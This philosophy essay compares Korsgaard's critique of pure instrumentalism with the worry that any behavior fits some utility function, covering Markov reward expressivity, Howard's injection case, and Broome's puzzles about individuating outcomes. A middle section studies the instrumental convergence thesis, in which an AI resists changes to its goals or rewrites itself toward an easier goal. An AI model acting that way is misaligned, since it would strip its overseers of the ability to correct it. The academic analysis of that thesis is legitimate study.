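In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. The reward for a step is usually allowed to depend only on the current state, the action and the next state, not on earlier events. Such a reward is called a Markov reward.

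Suppose the agent with three choices makes them all in the same unchanging room. Under a Markov reward, going left always earns l and going right always earns r, so LRL earns 2l + r. To be optimal, LRL must earn at least as much as LLL, which earns 3l, so r cannot be less than l. It must also earn at least as much as RRR, which earns 3r, so l cannot be less than r. The two rewards must therefore be equal, which leaves the agent indifferent among all eight histories. A function of whole histories could instead make LRL the only optimal one.

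*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies which tasks Markov rewards can express. Under one of its definitions, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses the task if it makes all the acceptable policies equally good and every other policy worse. In one example, an agent's state is its position on a grid, and its task is to always move in the same direction. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, but no Markov reward expresses this task.

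A smaller example of theirs shows why. An agent has two states and two actions, and its task is to take a different action in each state. Suppose for simplicity that it visits each state once, whatever it does. One acceptable policy takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, and the other does the reverse. The two unacceptable policies take the same action in both states. Between them, the acceptable policies take each action once in each state, and so do the unacceptable ones, so both pairs earn the same total. If each acceptable policy earns 10, the unacceptable ones earn 20 between them, so at least one of them earns 10 or more.

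*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves the general result that if several actions are optimal in one state and several in another, every combination of them is optimal. A Markov reward therefore cannot make two actions in different states each optimal but their combination suboptimal.

Such cases are common. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. They tested each set with an efficient algorithm they had found, which either constructs a reward that expresses the set or shows that none exists. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets were inexpressible, and the proportion grew as the policies in a set became less alike.

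Despite these results, we can still fit a Markov reward to a single policy that depends only on the current state and never randomizes. If the agent runs forever, we can reward whatever action the policy takes in each state, as in Shah's recipe. But we cannot always make that policy better than every other. In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also discusses, two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches under either. They therefore earn the same rewards, so no reward function can rank one above the other.

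Abel and colleagues had practical reasons for leaving out rewards that depend on history. A reward usually stands for the immediate worth of a situation, and the number of possible histories grows so fast that an agent may be unable to learn from rewards for them. But a reward for whole histories could easily express the task on the grid by giving 1 if all the moves were in the same direction and 0 otherwise. We could also make the agent's last move part of its state. A Markov reward could then favor repeating that move or doing the opposite, which is the policy that produced LRL.

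Designers often don't decide what counts as a state, because many modern agents construct their own states from what they observe. In *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, three of Abel's co-authors, argue that the Markov assumption is what allows researchers to treat reinforcement learning as a purely instrumentalist theory of maximizing reward, and that the states an agent constructs may never satisfy that assumption. They propose adding a second principle, coherence, by which they mean a fit between an agent and its environment, not the consistency of preferences that decision theorists mean by the word.

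## Is Korsgaard's problem the same as the problem about utility functions?

Korsgaard's argument and Shah's recipe both leave us with a standard that no agent can fail to meet. Korsgaard was writing about what can be rationally required of people, and Shah about what we can expect of machines, so comparing them takes some interpretation. Both arguments seem to have the following form.

1. A standard requires an agent's behavior to serve its end.
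2. Nothing limits what that end can be.
3. We know what the end is only from the behavior.
4. Whatever the agent does, there is some end that its behavior serves.
5. So whatever the agent does meets the standard, and the standard forbids nothing.

| | Korsgaard's argument | The argument about utility functions |
|---|---|---|
| The standard | Take the means to your ends | Maximize expected utility |
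| What it leaves open | The end | The utility function |
| What we go by | The person's conduct | The agent's policy |
| What we say about an apparent failure | The end changed | The utility function was a different one |

The argument needs both the second step and the third. If staying alive were the only end that counted, Howard would fail by refusing the injection, however we learned what he wanted. And if a brain scan could show us what he wanted, he might fail even if nothing limited his ends.

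To compare the two arguments on a single case, suppose that Howard paid a $50 deposit on Monday to book his injection. On Thursday he sees the needle and refuses the injection, so he will die. His refusal suggests that he prefers dying $50 poorer to living $50 poorer. If he likes money at all, he would prefer to die with the $50, as he would have done had he stayed at home on Monday. So paying the deposit looks like a mistake.

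Neither Korsgaard's instrumentalist nor someone who fits a utility function to Howard's behavior can find anything wrong with what he did. The instrumentalist says that Howard's end was to live on Monday and to avoid the needle on Thursday, so each choice served the end he had when he made it. The person fitting a utility function assigns 1 to the history in which Howard pays and then refuses, and 0 to every other history, so Howard had the same utility function all week and maximized it.

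Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed a similar puzzle in section 201 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A rule cannot determine what to do if we can interpret it so that any action accords with it. Elsewhere in the book, a pupil who is supposed to keep adding two writes 1,000, 1,004, 1,008. We could say that he is following a rule to add two up to 1,000 and four after that. Wittgenstein points out that we could just as easily interpret a rule so that any given action conflicts with it, and then there would be neither accord nor conflict.

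The same is true of utility functions. If we swap the ones and zeros in Shah's recipe, the agent's policy gets the lowest possible score at every step. So every such agent maximizes one utility function and minimizes another, and neither fact is informative.

Nobody gave Howard an end, whereas the pupil's teacher gave him a rule, and we are asking what it means. Wittgenstein responds that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it, and that people show this grasp in what they call following the rule and going against it. Korsgaard's comparison between willing and speaking English is close to this. In a footnote to her 1999 lecture, she says that if people either spoke English perfectly or did not speak it at all, the rules of English would stop applying to anyone who broke one. In fact, someone can break a rule while recognizably trying to speak English, because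 the rules guide her efforts in general. Similarly, to tell whether Howard is trying to get well and failing, we would have to look at more than what he did on Thursday.

### Binding an agent and predicting one

Korsgaard asks what could bind Howard, while Shah asks what we can predict about an AI system from the fact that it maximizes some utility function. A norm that nobody can violate can't guide anyone, just as we can't predict anything from a hypothesis that fits all behavior. But a principle that is useless for guidance can still be useful for prediction, and vice versa.

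The instrumentalist in Korsgaard's lecture believes that people stop wanting something once they understand it would harm their happiness. Even if this cannot be a principle of reason, it is a bold prediction. Korsgaard thinks it is false, and quotes the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler, who observed that people every day sacrifice their greatest known interest to "fancy, inquisitiveness, love, or hatred."

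A norm can also bind someone without helping others predict what she will do. A woman who has privately vowed to do penance can hold herself to the vow and know when she has broken it. Her neighbors see only that she walks barefoot in the snow, and they can't predict what she will do next.

Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, distinguish using expected utility theory to predict and explain what people do from using it to give advice or as a criterion of rational choice. Dreier (1996), in *Rational Preference*, asks what "utility" would have to mean for the theory to work as an account of practical rationality. Korsgaard's argument applies most directly to the theory as advice, and Shah's to the theory as a source of predictions.

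Korsgaard comes close to the problem about utility when she discusses the advice to maximize the satisfaction of your interests. If your interests are whatever reason favors pursuing, she says, the advice is an empty tautology. If they are just your desires, the advice has content, but someone has to explain why you should give up a desire when satisfying it would lower your total satisfaction. She finds the economists' word "preference" even more misleading, because it suggests a ranking but leaves unclear whether the ranking comes from reason or from the strength of your desires.

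### Changing ends and keeping one utility function

When the instrumentalist says that Howard's end changed between Monday and Thursday, she is describing an event, so we can ask when it happened, what caused it, and whether he should have resisted it. Korsgaard gives a reason for resisting in another footnote to the lecture. Someone who gave up an end whenever difficulty, boredom or temptation made her reluctant to take the means could not be said to have a will at all. She would be no different from her impulses, a "disunified heap" in Korsgaard's phrase. Howard may be allowed to change his ends, but if he did so whenever he felt like it, he would not count as having any.

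We can't make this criticism if we use a utility function over whole histories, because on that description the goal never changed. The same is true of a machine that makes paperclips until Friday and bakes cakes from then on. We can say that its goal changed on Friday, or that it always had the goal of making paperclips until Friday and cakes afterwards. If we allow goals of the second kind, we can describe every agent as keeping the same goal forever.

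Whether agents keep their goals matters to the instrumental convergence thesis, according to which we can expect a superintelligent AI to pursue certain intermediate goals whatever its ultimate goals are, because they are useful for almost anything. Preserving its ultimate goals is supposed to be one of these. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives the usual argument. A system that cares only about maximizing a utility function will never choose an action that it foresees would alter that function, because it would then stop maximizing the function it has now.

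In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject this argument. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for reasons. The convergence thesis concerns only means-rationality. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has. While the agent still has the goal, it has not yet failed to achieve it by abandoning it, and by the time it does fail, it no longer has the goal.

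In an example from the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers her some. She gives up this goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. On Southan and colleagues' view, she was never instrumentally irrational, because nobody offered her cake until Tuesday, when she no longer had the goal. Korsgaard thought pure instrumentalism was defective because a pure instrumentalist could always excuse people by saying that their ends had changed. Southan and colleagues accept a similar result and use it against a claim about AI.

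### When does giving up a goal count as a mistake?

One critic replies with another example. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and leave the wall unfinished. She knows this and does not press it. The critic thinks she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still has the goal and is rejecting a necessary means to it. People are instrumentally irrational when they fail to take the necessary means to their goal, and this can happen before they fail to achieve it.

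Southan and colleagues anticipate this reply and call it the delay objection. They grant that an agent is normally irrational if it ensures that it will later lack the means to its goals. They make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because the agent will no longer have that goal when the failure occurs.

The critic seems to be right about Marian. At the last moment when she could press the button, she still intends the wall to be blue, knows that she has to press it, and does not intend to. Way counts this combination of attitudes as instrumentally irrational. But someone who drops an end may never have it. If Howard stopped caring about living as soon as he saw the needle, there was no moment at which he intended to live and did not intend to have the injection.

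A machine that changes its goal by rewriting its own code is more like Marian than like Howard, because it has to start rewriting while it still has the old goal. Another participant in the discussion makes much the same point, that an agent starts every action before the action takes effect. The timing problem is therefore least convincing when an AI deliberately alters itself, which is the case that matters most to the convergence thesis.

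Much also depends on what the goal is. Suppose that a machine can make 10 paperclips a day for two days, and that after the first day it can replace its goal with that of baking cakes, of which it can make 50 a day. If it judges both days by its present goal, keeping the goal is worth 20 and replacing it is worth only 10. If it judges each day by the goal it will have on that day, keeping the goal is still worth 20, but replacing it is worth 10 + 50 = 60. A commenter writes the two ways of judging as

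E[Σₜ V₀(sₜ)] and E[Σₜ Vₜ(sₜ)],

where sₜ is the state of the world at time t, V₀ is how the agent values states at the start, and Vₜ is how it values them at time t. E stands for the expected value of the total. An agent of the first kind resists having its goal changed. An agent of the second kind would like to give itself the easiest goal it can find.

Several participants conclude that Southan and colleagues must be thinking of either the second kind of agent or an extremely short-sighted one. Southan denies both. He says an agent could look far ahead and judge by its current goal, yet regard failing at that goal as irrelevant in a future where it no longer has it. But then the agent's goal seems closer to "the wall should be blue for as long as I want it to be" than to "the wall should be blue," and an agent with the first goal loses nothing by giving it up. Another participant suspects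 that Southan and colleagues are thinking of goals that are not desires, and doubts that people would ordinarily call these goals.

Southan also says that the argument is not a prediction about what an agent will do. Preserving a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, so doing so is usually rational, and AIs might also preserve their goals for reasons unrelated to instrumental rationality. The convergence thesis is a prediction, and it could be true even if rationality did not forbid giving up a goal. Gallow finds in *Instrumental Convergence?* that instrumental rationality biases an agent towards choices that preserve its desires, even if those desires are picked at random. Such a bias could make goal preservation likely without making it a requirement.

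### Fitting beliefs as well as ends

Korsgaard holds Howard's beliefs fixed. He knows that he will die without the injection, so only his ends can explain why he refuses it. An observer fitting a utility function to behavior may also have to guess the agent's beliefs, and she can then account for the behavior by adjusting either the utility function or the beliefs.

Suppose that dying is worth 0 to Howard, living is worth v, and facing the needle has disutility c. He thinks the injection will save him with probability p, so he maximizes expected utility by refusing if pv is less than c. If c is 12, his refusal fits a man who trusts the medicine but does not much care whether he lives, with p = 0.9 and v = 10, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. It equally fits a man who cares ten times as much about living but has little faith in the medicine, with p = 0.1 and v = 100, since 0.1 × 100 = 10.

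We can even explain the deposit by changing the beliefs we attribute to Howard. Perhaps he thought on Monday that he was paying for a pill. Suppose he likes being cured by a pill best, then dying with his $50, then dying without it, and likes the injection least. Paying on Monday and refusing on Thursday both make sense given this one ranking. His ends never changed, and the ranking does not depend on the path he took to any result. So limiting what utility can depend on may achieve nothing if we can attribute any beliefs we like to the agent.

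People can do this to themselves as well. Someone who is instrumentally incoherent can become coherent just by ceasing to believe that the means is necessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, this seems intuitively less rational than dropping the end or intending the means. If Howard decides that his illness will clear up by itself just because he has seen the needle, his attitudes are coherent again, but he has no evidence for his new belief.

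An instrumentalist can say this without abandoning her view. She thinks reason sets no standards for ends, but she need not think the same of beliefs. An observer who assigns beliefs to an agent can also check them against what the agent has seen and heard. If Howard's appointment letter mentioned an injection, he probably did not expect a pill. The problem about utility functions is broader than Korsgaard's because the observer is free to change the assigned beliefs, but this freedom is the easiest part of the problem to limit.

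### Does the agent have the end we assign?

The fourth step in the shared argument is that some end fits whatever the agent does. It does not follow that the agent has that end. Meacham and Weisberg say that we could represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but this does not make it one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, who maximizes expected utility, acquires the beliefs and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but keeps his old preferences between options. The theorem would still assign him the same probabilities and utilities as before, but these would no longer describe what he believes or values, and he would no longer be maximizing expected utility.

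Perhaps the largest difference between the two problems is that only Korsgaard's instrumentalist makes a claim about Howard that could be false. She says that his end on Thursday was to avoid the needle, and she concludes this only because she thinks that what people do settles what they want most. The claim that some utility function fits Howard's week is mathematical, and it is true whatever goes on in his head. To reach an equally strong conclusion about utility, we would have to add that an agent has a utility function whenever one fits its preferences.

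Meacham and Weisberg consider what happens to utility if we do add this. Some people drive three extra miles for gas that is 10 cents a gallon cheaper, although the extra driving costs more than they save. Many will cross town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not on a $2,295 computer. We could say that they love a bargain, or that saving $10 pleases them more when they buy groceries. But if utility includes every impulse and habit that affects a choice, it is only what remains of a person's preferences once we have taken her beliefs into account. The claims that people maximize utility and that they should do so are then both trivial.

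Meacham and Weisberg also discuss a dieter who gives in to a craving. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey suggested that such a person prefers to have the treat but would prefer not to have that preference. They object that, on this account, the dieter still does what is best according to his own preferences. He cannot change those preferences on the spot, so Jeffrey's account gives us no reason to criticize him. Howard's position in the clinic is much the same. We might say that he wishes he minded needles less, but if his refusal shows what he values most, his wish gives us no grounds for saying he chose wrongly.

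Sometimes there may be no earlier end or utility function to discover. The philosopher Kim draws on evidence that people often construct their preferences when they face a decision. If Howard had never weighed the needle against his life until Thursday, it would be wrong to say that he had ranked them one way and then changed his mind. Kim thinks this evidence seriously challenges the demand that all of a person's beliefs and desires cohere. He begins instead with a smaller demand, for coherence relative to a particular goal. Howard could fail this demand, but only if there is a fact about which goal he has.

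### What would solve each problem?

Korsgaard's solution is to add norms for ends. Her 1997 paper traces the authority of both instrumental and moral reason to the agent's autonomy, or capacity to govern herself. Some ordinary judgments support her view that ends need norms. Wallace observes that we don't seem to be under any real requirement to take the means to something we merely happen to desire. If I feel a passing urge to own a canoe, I am not irrational for failing to look for one. A utility function cannot capture this distinction between a desire and an end, because it assigns a number to owning the canoe without recording whether I have made owning it my end.

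Adding norms for ends does not guarantee that anyone can violate them. Critics raise this difficulty, known as the problem of bad action, against Korsgaard's own moral theory. She holds that following the categorical imperative, Kant's basic moral principle, is part of being an agent, which makes it hard to see how an agent could act immorally. Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, answers by distinguishing rules that regulate what people do from rules that make a practice what it is. On this account, the categorical imperative is both kinds of rule for morality, and an agent can violate it as a rule that regulates conduct.

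A skeptic could instead accept that the instrumental principle is empty. *Against All Reason?* argues that a satisfactory instrumental norm would have to be one that people could violate and would also have to meet a criterion of "reasonable expectation." Some versions of the norm meet one criterion or the other, but none meets both. The paper concludes that there is probably no such norm, and that each desire for an end creates its own requirement to pursue the means. This explains why Howard should have the injection if he wants to live, but it leaves him with an opposing requirement to avoid the needle.

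The problem about utility functions may need a weaker remedy than Korsgaard's. For example, if utility depends only on final position and no two positions have equal utility, the agent in the corridor cannot have maximized utility on both of its walks. This restriction makes it possible for the agent to fail without specifying where it should go. Independent evidence about where it was trying to go would also make failure possible, without restricting what it can want.

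So there are three ways to stop a standard of rationality from being empty, and they give different verdicts on Howard.

- **Limits on ends.** Some ends are irrational, or some are required. If reason forbids preferring death to a moment's pain, Howard's refusal is a mistake whatever he did on Monday.
- **Limits on what preferences are about.** An agent's preferences can depend on some features of an outcome but not others. If only results matter to Howard, his ranking of them stays the same all week, and he knew on Monday about the needle and how he would react to it, then paying the deposit and refusing the injection cannot both be right. Had he stayed at home from the start, he would have made no mistake.
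- **Independent evidence.** We find out what an agent wants from something other than the behavior we are judging. If Howard's plans and later regrets show that he wanted to live more than he wanted to avoid the needle, even while he was refusing, then the refusal was his mistake. If they show that he never wanted the treatment and booked it only to please his wife, he may have made none.

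## When do two outcomes count as different?

Howard's deposit and his refusal conflict if an outcome is only a result, such as living with $50 less, but not if an outcome is a whole week. So before we can tell whether anyone's preferences are consistent, we have to decide when two outcomes count as different. Philosophers call this the individuation of outcomes. John Broome used it to argue against a popular middle position, on which rationality requires a person's preferences to fit together but no preference is irrational by itself.

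Broome's example is Maurice, who can stay at home, visit Rome or go mountaineering. As Filipović explains in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (2024), Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. He prefers home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay in. (Turning them down for Rome doesn't trouble him, since that seems cultured.) With H for home, R for Rome and M for the mountains, his preferences are

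H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H.

They run in a circle, which transitivity forbids. Yet Maurice has explained each of them, and it is hard to call him irrational.

The usual defense is that Maurice has four outcomes in view and not three. Staying at home having turned down Rome (H_R) is just a quiet time at home. Staying at home having turned down the mountains (H_M) is a quiet time at home as a coward. His preferences are then

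H_R ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H_M,

and the circle has gone.

### Removing any cycle

The same defense also works for people whose preferences make no sense. Filipović describes an investor, Herb, who wants only a high return and is choosing among shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen. His feelings about buying a share depend on what the alternative is, and he prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. If we split "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative was Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative was Volkswagen," Herb is as consistent as Maurice.

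We can remove every cycle by counting an option as a different outcome depending on what the person turned down to get it. Maurice's three choices then involve six outcomes, and we can give a utility of 1 to each outcome he picks and 0 to each one he turns down.

| Choice | Utility 1 | Utility 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | Home, having turned down Rome | Rome, having turned down home |
| Rome or the mountains | Rome, having turned down the mountains | The mountains, having turned down Rome |
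| The mountains or home | The mountains, having turned down home | Home, having turned down the mountains |

Transitivity applies only when some outcome appears in two comparisons, and no outcome in the table does. Ten options would give 45 pairs and 90 outcomes, and we could fill in the ones and zeros to match whatever the person chose. This is Shah's recipe, except that each outcome records a rejected alternative instead of a whole history.

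In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood points out a problem with splitting everything in this way. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes that the same outcome can appear in different lotteries. We measured the utility of a holiday in Bangkok by comparing it with a series of lotteries between Cardiff and Amsterdam until the traveler was indifferent. If Bangkok becomes a new outcome whenever the alternative changes, we are no longer measuring the utility of a single outcome. We can still write down ones and zeros, but they only record what she picked. So a theorist who thinks that utility is only what the theorem constructs cannot split outcomes to remove every cycle and still claim to have derived a utility function.

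Such a theorist also cannot easily avoid the problem by saying that reasonable people's choices never depend on what else is available. Wedgwood considers someone who cannot rank a career in the army against a career in the church. If those are her only options, she regards both as eligible. If we add the same army career with a salary $500 higher, the original army career is no longer eligible, but the church still is. She therefore favors the church over the original army career only when the better-paid army career is available.

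### Broome's dilemma

In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome argues against followers of Hume who think that no preference is irrational by itself. He distinguishes extreme Humeans, who put no rational limits on preferences, from moderate Humeans, who think a person cannot rationally hold certain sets of preferences together. Moderate Humeans accept consistency requirements such as transitivity. They also accept a requirement about means, that it is irrational to prefer act B to act A if you prefer what A leads to and don't favor either act for its own sake.

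That requirement contains the loophole that worried Korsgaard. If Howard prefers to refuse the injection even though he prefers the result of having it, we can say that he has an intrinsic preference against injections. Broome argues that transitivity has a loophole too, and that a moderate Humean cannot close it.

To close it, we have to limit either how we split outcomes or what preferences people may have between the split outcomes. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome offers a rule for each.

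- **Individuation:** we count outcomes as different when some difference between them makes it rational to prefer one, and otherwise we count them as the same.
- **Indifference:** we may split outcomes as finely as we like, but a person must be indifferent between two outcomes when no difference between them makes it rational to prefer one.

Suppose that turning down the mountains is not a good reason for Maurice to think worse of staying at home. Under the rule of individuation, H_R and H_M are then the same outcome, and he is back with H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H. Under the rule of indifference they are different outcomes, but he must be indifferent between them, which gives

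H_R ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H_M ~ H_R.

That is a circle as well. So it makes no difference which rule we adopt, and under both of them transitivity forbids something.

But both rules also imply that some preferences are irrational in themselves. If Herb would rather own Fiat shares that he chose over Renault than the same shares chosen over Volkswagen, he is irrational under Broome's rules for that preference alone, however well it fits with his other preferences. A Humean cannot accept this. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, quotes Broome's verdict on the moderate Humean: "She must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean."

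Broome is willing to give up the Humean view. He calls a difference that makes a preference rational a justifier, and thinks a justifier has to affect how good an outcome is. If turning down the trip to the mountains really is cowardly, Maurice has a justifier and his preferences are rational. Herb presumably has none, because a share in Fiat pays the same whatever else he could have bought.

Filipović objects that it is often unclear what counts as a justifier. Suppose that Maurice doesn't worry about cowardice, but knows that if he stays at home he will watch a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after turning down a trip to the mountains. To decide whether feeling silly makes staying at home worse, we have to know whether Maurice may reasonably distinguish the two ways of being at home, which is what the theory of justifiers was supposed to determine. Filipović also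 asks why Maurice should follow the rule if it requires him to ignore a feeling that matters to him.

Someone who believes in objective value might accept these difficulties in applying Broome's rules. The argument is more vulnerable in assuming that only reason could limit how finely outcomes are split, because Maurice might be able to set a limit himself.

### Does Maurice care how he came to be at home?

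James Dreier, who hopes that Humeans are right about practical rationality, takes this view in *Rational preference*. He would ask whether Maurice prefers the mountains to home because he cares about what it means to choose one over the other. If Maurice does care, we may split "home" into two outcomes, and his preferences are consistent. They are irrational if he hadn't noticed that they ran in a circle, or if he had noticed but didn't care about the relation between the alternatives.

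Dreier also suggests how to check. If Maurice prefers H_R to Rome and Rome to the mountains, transitivity requires him to prefer H_R to the mountains, which means preferring home to the mountains when there is nothing cowardly about staying at home. He can never make this choice, because whenever he could go to the mountains, staying at home means turning them down. Dreier calls such a preference non-practical. Maurice can still find out whether he has it, for example by asking himself whether he would be relieved if an avalanche closed the mountains and he had to stay at home.

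Decision theorists have long based theories of choice on choices that nobody can make. Leonard Savage's 1954 version of expected utility theory requires preferences over every way of pairing outcomes with circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone wondering whether to buy lemonade. If one outcome is "I drink lemonade in hot weather," Savage's theory includes an option that produces this outcome when the weather is cold.

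To illustrate what Dreier's test requires, suppose Rome is worth 7 to Maurice and the mountains 5. Staying at home must be worth more than 7 when he has turned down Rome and less than 5 when he has turned down the mountains, so cowardice must lower the value of home by more than 2. If home is worth 10 without cowardice and 2 with it, all three of his choices make sense. If cowardice lowers the value by only 1, no value for home will work, and he cannot use cowardice to explain his circular preferences.

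Mamou uses two more characters to argue that passing Dreier's test is neither necessary nor sufficient for being rational. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice but for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome because she gets homesick in Rome when she knows she could have stayed at home. She seems as reasonable as Maurice. Yet nothing in her story suggests that she would prefer home to the mountains if only Rome had been the alternative, so she seems to fail the test. Alanis is just like Mauricette except that she happens to have that preference. She passes, but the preference has nothing to do with why her choices run in a circle.

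This objection works only if we decide in advance that "home" is the option to split. What changes for Mauricette is Rome. Going there is one thing when she could have stayed at home (R_H) and another when she could have gone to the mountains (R_M), and her preferences are

R_M ≻ M ≻ H ≻ R_H.

Transitivity then requires her to prefer Rome without homesickness to staying at home, and someone who loves the city probably does. The same question is the right one to ask about Alanis. Mamou anticipates this kind of reply and complains that people would have to check a great many imaginary comparisons before they could call themselves rational. But a person only needs to check the comparisons that her own explanation relies on.

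Filipović thinks Herb is the harder case, because he can pass the test too. He passes if he would prefer Fiat-when-the-alternative-was-Renault to Volkswagen, and so on. These preferences do not make his choices look less circular, and Dreier cannot explain why they make Herb rational.

How bad this is depends on what Herb believes and wants. Filipović tells us that he wants only a high return. If so, he cannot also care which other shares were available. If he believes that Fiat will pay less when Volkswagen is the alternative, he is mistaken about the stock market, and Humeans have always allowed themselves to criticize beliefs. Or he may want, for its own sake, not to pass up Volkswagen for Fiat, and be willing to accept a lower return to avoid it. That end is bizarre, but a Humean who can tolerate someone preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger can probably tolerate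 this preference too.

Dreier concedes to Broome that his own test rules out no pattern of choices among things people can really choose, since anyone who makes the right imaginary comparisons can pass it. Broome's conclusion that a moderate Humean must allow "any pattern of practical preferences whatsoever" seems correct, but it is not obviously a disaster. The instrumental requirement, read as a ban on a combination of attitudes, doesn't rule out any action by itself either. Similarly, transitivity can forbid Maurice to both choose as he does and not care about cowardice. That is a real prohibition only if there is a fact about whether he cares, and his three choices cannot settle it.

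### Taking the description as given

Mamou thinks that a Humean doesn't need to answer Broome. Decision theorists always start from a description of the problem, and they assume that it includes everything the agent cares about. When they ask you to choose between bets on the color of a ball drawn from an urn, they assume that you care about the money and don't enjoy one color more than another. If you did, the outcomes would have to include the color.

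Maurice can describe his situation with three outcomes or with four, but he cannot claim that both descriptions include everything he cares about and nothing more. If three outcomes are enough, his preferences are intransitive and he is irrational, but if he needs four, he is not. We can use decision theory to evaluate his preferences under either description, but not to determine which description is right. Mamou leaves that question to a separate theory of representation, which nobody has yet developed. On this view, Broome has made a category mistake, because moderate Humeanism is a claim about preferences over outcomes that have already been described, so it neither permits nor forbids any way of splitting them.

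Mamou has a good reason for keeping the two jobs apart. If we could always attribute an apparent inconsistency to how we described the outcomes, we could never show that someone had reasoned badly. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people imagine that a disease will kill 600 people. Most prefer a program that will save 200 people for certain to one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. But most also prefer a program with a one-in-three chance that nobody will die and a two-in-three chance that 600 will to one under which 400 people will die for certain. The two pairs of programs have the same numbers of survivors and deaths, so the answers look inconsistent. Mamou points out that calling them inconsistent assumes that people care only about how many live and die, and that they see no difference between failing to save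 someone and letting that person die. We would have to learn this from the people in the experiment, because we can't derive it from the axioms.

One might hope to avoid the question by using Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which the value of an option does not depend on how finely we divide it. The value of staying at home is the average of the values of its different forms, weighted by how likely each is. With the numbers above, if Maurice thinks there is an even chance that staying at home would be cowardly, it is worth

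0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.

But when Maurice chooses, he already knows what he would be turning down, and so whether staying at home is worth 10 or 2. His choices form the same cycle as before. Mamou concludes that Jeffrey's theory, like Savage's, does not settle whether Maurice has described his own problem correctly.

This defense of Humeanism is weaker than it seems. Mamou admits that someone might still refute the Humean at the earlier stage of choosing the description. Humeans hold a view about what reason requires of people, and they can't protect it by leaving the difficult choice of description to another theory. Filipović gives the example of Herb, who can truthfully say that the alternatives on offer matter to him and that a complete description of his problem must mention them. If the theory of representation lets everyone decide what is relevant, Herb can count four outcomes. If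 it rejects some people's judgments of relevance, that restriction determines which outcomes count as different, and Mamou's assumption of a complete description adds nothing.

### Keeping the outcomes coarse

Filipović believes that every attempt to save transitivity by splitting outcomes runs into one of two problems. If the person's own interests determine which outcomes count as different, those interests both divide up the outcomes and rank them, so we should not expect inconsistency. If something else determines this, we need a theory of which interests count, and rationality is no longer just a matter of consistency. Such a theory may also vary from place to place, because local ideas about courage determine whether turning down a mountain trip is cowardly and whether that matters.

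He therefore suggests that we stop splitting outcomes. An outcome should be something a person can choose and end up with regardless of the alternatives, so staying home is the same outcome whatever else Maurice could have done. A stolen $100 and a $100 gift can still be different outcomes, because the difference is where the money came from, not what else was available. Maurice's preferences are then intransitive, and Filipović accepts that they may also be rational. He gives up transitivity as a universal requirement and keeps it for situations where it helps. If Maurice finds all three options acceptable, for example, he can take the first one available. Filipović draws on Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who judges decision rules by how well they perform in a given environment.

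This proposal makes it possible to violate transitivity, as Broome wanted, but only by allowing that some people who violate it have done nothing wrong. It also may not avoid the question it was meant to avoid. To judge how well Maurice's rule performs, we have to know what he is trying to achieve. A rule that often leaves him at home when he could have been in the mountains performs badly if we count avoiding cowardice as a success, but it may perform well if we count only where he ends up. So we still have to decide whether the two ways of being at home are different, but now we decide when we score the rule instead of when we list the outcomes.

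### The last apple

Filipović and Broome both treat Maurice's circle as at least an apparent inconsistency. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen denied that choices can be inconsistent by themselves. The statements "it is raining" and "it is not raining" contradict each other, but choices are not statements. To say that two choices conflict, we have to refer to something outside them, such as what the person is trying to do.

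In one of Sen's examples, a dinner guest takes an apple from a fruit basket if there are two, but politely takes nothing if that same apple is the only one left. This breaks a standard condition on consistent choice, that removing an option you did not choose should not change your choice. But anyone with decent manners would understand her behavior. If she made the same choices while trying to eat as much fruit as possible, leaving the last apple would be a mistake.

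Mamou describes another of Sen's cases, in which politeness produces a circle of preferences. Your host offers you two pieces of fruit and will eat the one you leave. You take a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But between the big apple and the small one, you take the small one, so as not to seem greedy. Here too, we can remove the circle by including politeness in the outcomes. Philip Pettit, whose views Mamou discusses, gives a general reason for doing so, which is that people choose things for their properties. Taking the small apple is polite only when the alternative is a big one.

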